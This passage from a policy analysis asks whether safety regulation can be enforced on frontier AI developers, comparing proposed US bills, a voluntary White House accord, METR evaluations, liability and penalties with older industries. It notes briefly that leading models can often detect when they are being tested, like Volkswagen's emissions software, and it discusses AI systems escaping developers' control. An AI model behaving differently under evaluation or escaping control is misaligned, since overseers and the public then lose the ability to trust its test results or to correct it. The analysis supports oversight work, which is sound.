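Usage records could also help by showing how much customers spend on jobs that run unattended for days, and how often people who could let an agent work alone choose to approve its actions instead. It would be especially useful to know whether they stop approving actions as agents become more reliable. Insurance prices are another source of evidence, because a company that pays much more to insure an autonomous agent has a financial reason to choose a restricted one.

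## Could the rules that worked in these industries be enforced on AI developers?

AI developers in the United States meet fewer of the conditions for enforcing a costly safety rule than any of the five older industries. The leading developers are few enough to regulate, but the government has no clear legal power to keep a model off the market, and nobody has a test that shows whether a model is aligned.

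Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go further: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. Congress has not passed any of them, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

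| Condition | AI developers in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Every rival covered | Partial | Chinese developers and state projects |
| Few substitutes | Partial | Free models that anyone can download |
| Control of entry | Weak | Federal vetting is voluntary |
| Detection | Weak | No accepted test of alignment |
| Penalties | Weak | Small compared with the gain from cheating |
| Liability | Partial | The damage could exceed what any company can pay |

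*The scores are judgments on the same scale as the earlier table for the other industries.*

### Which developers would a rule reach?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers, far fewer than the 26 utilities that the nuclear operators' institute inspected. The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. A government can therefore find large developers by tracking chips, and could cut off the supply to any that broke the rules. But chips can still reach buyers who aren't supposed to have them. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed.

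Lawmakers usually try to spare small companies. The original FRONTIER Act, announced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), applied to companies that spend heavily on AI research. But a fixed spending threshold would soon miss dangerous models. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that needs $1 billion of computing today will need about $37 million of it in three years.

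American law also can't reach a developer that trains its models in China and has no business in the United States. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models when it was released in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a customer who dislikes the price or the limits of a regulated American model has a free substitute. Regulated developers would therefore have trouble passing on their safety costs in the price of routine work that an older model can do, just as oil refiners have trouble passing on a tax that their foreign competitors escape. They could charge more for the hardest work, where a few months' lead matters.

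Military projects would probably escape a civilian rule too, as the navy's reactors do.

### Keeping a model off the market

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). The MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory, which is the kind of control that made drug companies pay for trials.

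Controlling AI systems only when they are released leaves two gaps. First, a developer may use its most advanced system for its own research long before selling it, so the SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. Second, mistakes with downloadable models are permanent, because nobody can recall a model that people have copied to their own computers.

The regulator would also need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that it could enforce an approval requirement only to the extent that it had them. The institute adds that because there are so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would have independent organizations do the testing, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the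 companies.

### What can an evaluator check?

In a crash test, a car hits a barrier at a set speed, instruments in a dummy record the forces, and the car passes or fails. The organizers of a drug trial decide beforehand what outcome will count as success. AI researchers have no equivalent test for alignment, because they don't know what to measure in a model to predict how it will behave in untested situations.

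Scores on existing safety tests can also be misleading. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, cites studies in which models' safety scores correlated closely with their general ability, so a better score may only mean that the model is more capable. He concludes that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI."

More testing would not solve this by itself. A regulator could be 95 percent sure that a model does something disastrous in fewer than one task in a million after about three million test tasks without a failure. An AI system could complete those far faster than an airliner could fly a billion hours. But that assurance holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Leading AI models can often detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did during emissions tests.

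Evaluators with access inside a company can still learn a lot. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without supervision, examined four developers in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes what they provided:

- their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning
- private information about what those models could do
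- details of how the company used AI internally and monitored it

In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2025) also received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. An evaluator with this access can check whether a model is capable of serious harm, whether the company's monitoring would catch it, and whether the company's safety claims match its records. But it can't certify that the model is aligned. The companies also took part voluntarily and approved which private information METR could publish. METR takes no payment for these assessments, so it is more independent than an auditor the developer hires.

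The White House accord relies on auditors. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This requirement is much narrower than alignment, but an auditor can check it against records of what the models did.

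A commercial auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord also needs rules for auditors, because careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Outside certification of the chemical industry's voluntary program had no significant effect on accidents, which supports his argument.

Regulators might be able to manage without a direct test, as the FAA does for aircraft software. Like some nuclear regulators, an AI regulator could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. But the FAA had decades of accident investigations to show which precautions worked, while AI regulators would be judging arguments about systems with almost no such history.

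### Penalties and liability

The accord has no penalties. California passed a law on advanced AI in 2025 that allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in sales. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales. In the earlier example, a developer gained $20 billion by breaking a limit on capability. A 3 percent fine on its $60 billion in sales would be $1.8 billion, so the developer would profit from cheating even if the EU caught every violation.

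The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power may deter developers more than the penalties, because a developer that can't run its model loses all income from it.

People harmed by AI can already sue. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that American courts could use voluntary safety standards to decide whether a developer was negligent. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo because it had no working radio. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. An AI developer might be liable for skipping a cheap precaution even if its competitors also skipped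 it. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

Liability works badly for the largest risks. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has reason to spend only a hundredth of what the risk would justify on safety. Nuclear power has a similar gap because American law caps what the industry must pay for an accident, as Kierans and colleagues note. The nuclear regulator makes up for this by enforcing safety rules before anything goes wrong.

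### Could developers move abroad?

A rule on which models companies may sell in the United States would apply no matter where the companies trained them, just as drug approval applies no matter where a drug is made. Arbel thinks tax credits could have a similar effect, and he suggests a credit of perhaps 10 percent for customers who use certified AI. When the United States subsidized energy-efficient appliances, Korean manufacturers redesigned theirs to qualify.

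A rule on how developers train models would be easier to avoid. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country within hours, so a developer could train it abroad without needing to be near its customers. Moving suddenly would be difficult if the company had to build new data centers, which take years to build and need enormous amounts of electricity, but it could rent existing ones.

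The United States could close that route by refusing to admit any model trained in breach of the rules, if it could check how foreign developers trained theirs. The FDA has struggled to inspect drug factories abroad, and they are much easier to inspect than AI training. Without such checks, the United States would need an agreement with the other countries that have large data centers. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government in July to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that international meetings on AI have shifted their focus from safety to investment and adoption.

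### When one developer can harm everyone

An unsafe carmaker mostly harms its own customers and the people near their cars, so if four of five equally sized carmakers follow a braking rule, the country gets about four-fifths of the benefit. An AI system that escaped control could harm people who had never used it, even if the other four developers had taken precautions. An article in Resources compares AI to climate change because both risks are global and possibly irreversible, and no company has an incentive to slow down alone.

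The benefit of partial compliance depends on how much danger the noncompliant developer poses. Suppose there are five developers, and following the rules cuts each one's chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 percent.

| Chance that a developer causes a catastrophe if it ignores the rules | Total risk if none comply | If four comply | If all comply | Share of the full benefit from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
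| 10% | 41% | 14% | 5% | 76% |
| 50% | 97% | 52% | 5% | 49% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 90% | 5% | 10% |

*Invented figures. The calculation treats each developer's risk as independent of the others'.*

Partial compliance works almost as well for AI as for cars if each reckless developer is fairly unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It achieves little only if each reckless developer is nearly certain to cause one. People who believe that any sufficiently advanced AI would escape control with today's methods therefore have good reason to insist on universal rules. Those who think the danger is real but modest should welcome rules that cover most developers.

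The table may be too optimistic, because a developer that ignores the rules could win customers from the others and become more capable and more dangerous. The table also leaves out the benefit of a head start. If the unregulated developers are three to six months behind, the leaders can spend about that long on extra safety work before anyone overtakes them. They could use the time to find cheaper safety methods that even a reluctant competitor would adopt, or to warn governments about a danger they discovered.

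### Rules that take years and models that take months

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From the first passive-restraint proposal to air bags in every new car | 29 years |
| From Volvo's adoption of the three-point belt to a federal seat belt requirement | 9 years |
| From Congress's order for an automatic-braking standard to its current deadline | 8 years |
| From the Seveso release to the first European directive | 6 years |
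| From the passage of the SAFE AI Act to most of its measures taking effect | 18 months |
| Between the OpenAI models that METR evaluated in 2025 | Less than 4 months |

The last row comes from the dated list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. At that pace, OpenAI would release about 24 models in the time it takes for the automatic braking requirement to come into force, and four or five before most of the SAFE AI Act applied. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay in applying the Act its biggest problem.

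Congress has drafted AI bills quickly but has been slower to pass them. The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A law doesn't have to change as fast as the technology if it gives a regulator broad powers and leaves out the technical details. The 1962 requirement for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" still governs kinds of drugs that nobody had imagined then. Regulators who already have the power to act can also move fast, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply almost immediately, which makes it more useful against a fast-moving danger than the Act's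 detailed standards, though the regulator would still have to recognize the danger in time.

### Should AI borrow from other industries at all?

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation. In the older industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products meet that standard, and inspectors keep checking. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and decide for themselves what to do when a model crosses one. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to document their safety decisions as aviation companies do, and argue that this would lower legal risk for careful companies. Careless developers have more to gain from secrecy, so documentation would have to be compulsory.

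Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case against special rules for advanced AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. On this view, how fast new models appear matters much less than how fast people put them to important uses, and regulators will have time to respond.

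Narayanan and Kapoor support safety rules for particular high-risk uses, and give the example of the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after automated trading contributed to a stock market crash in 2010. They object to drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence, such as requiring a license to build powerful models. They argue that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone who relied on it. They would put resilience first, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their source.

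Resilience has an advantage over any licensing system because better security at a power company protects it against models from every developer, including those beyond the reach of American law. Their claim that AI's risks come mainly from its use in society, and not from its development, is weaker. In September 2026, ARI and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about companies losing control of models they had not yet released (ARI 2026). Slow adoption doesn't protect against an accident inside a developer's own data center, and rules for hospitals or stock exchanges wouldn't apply there.
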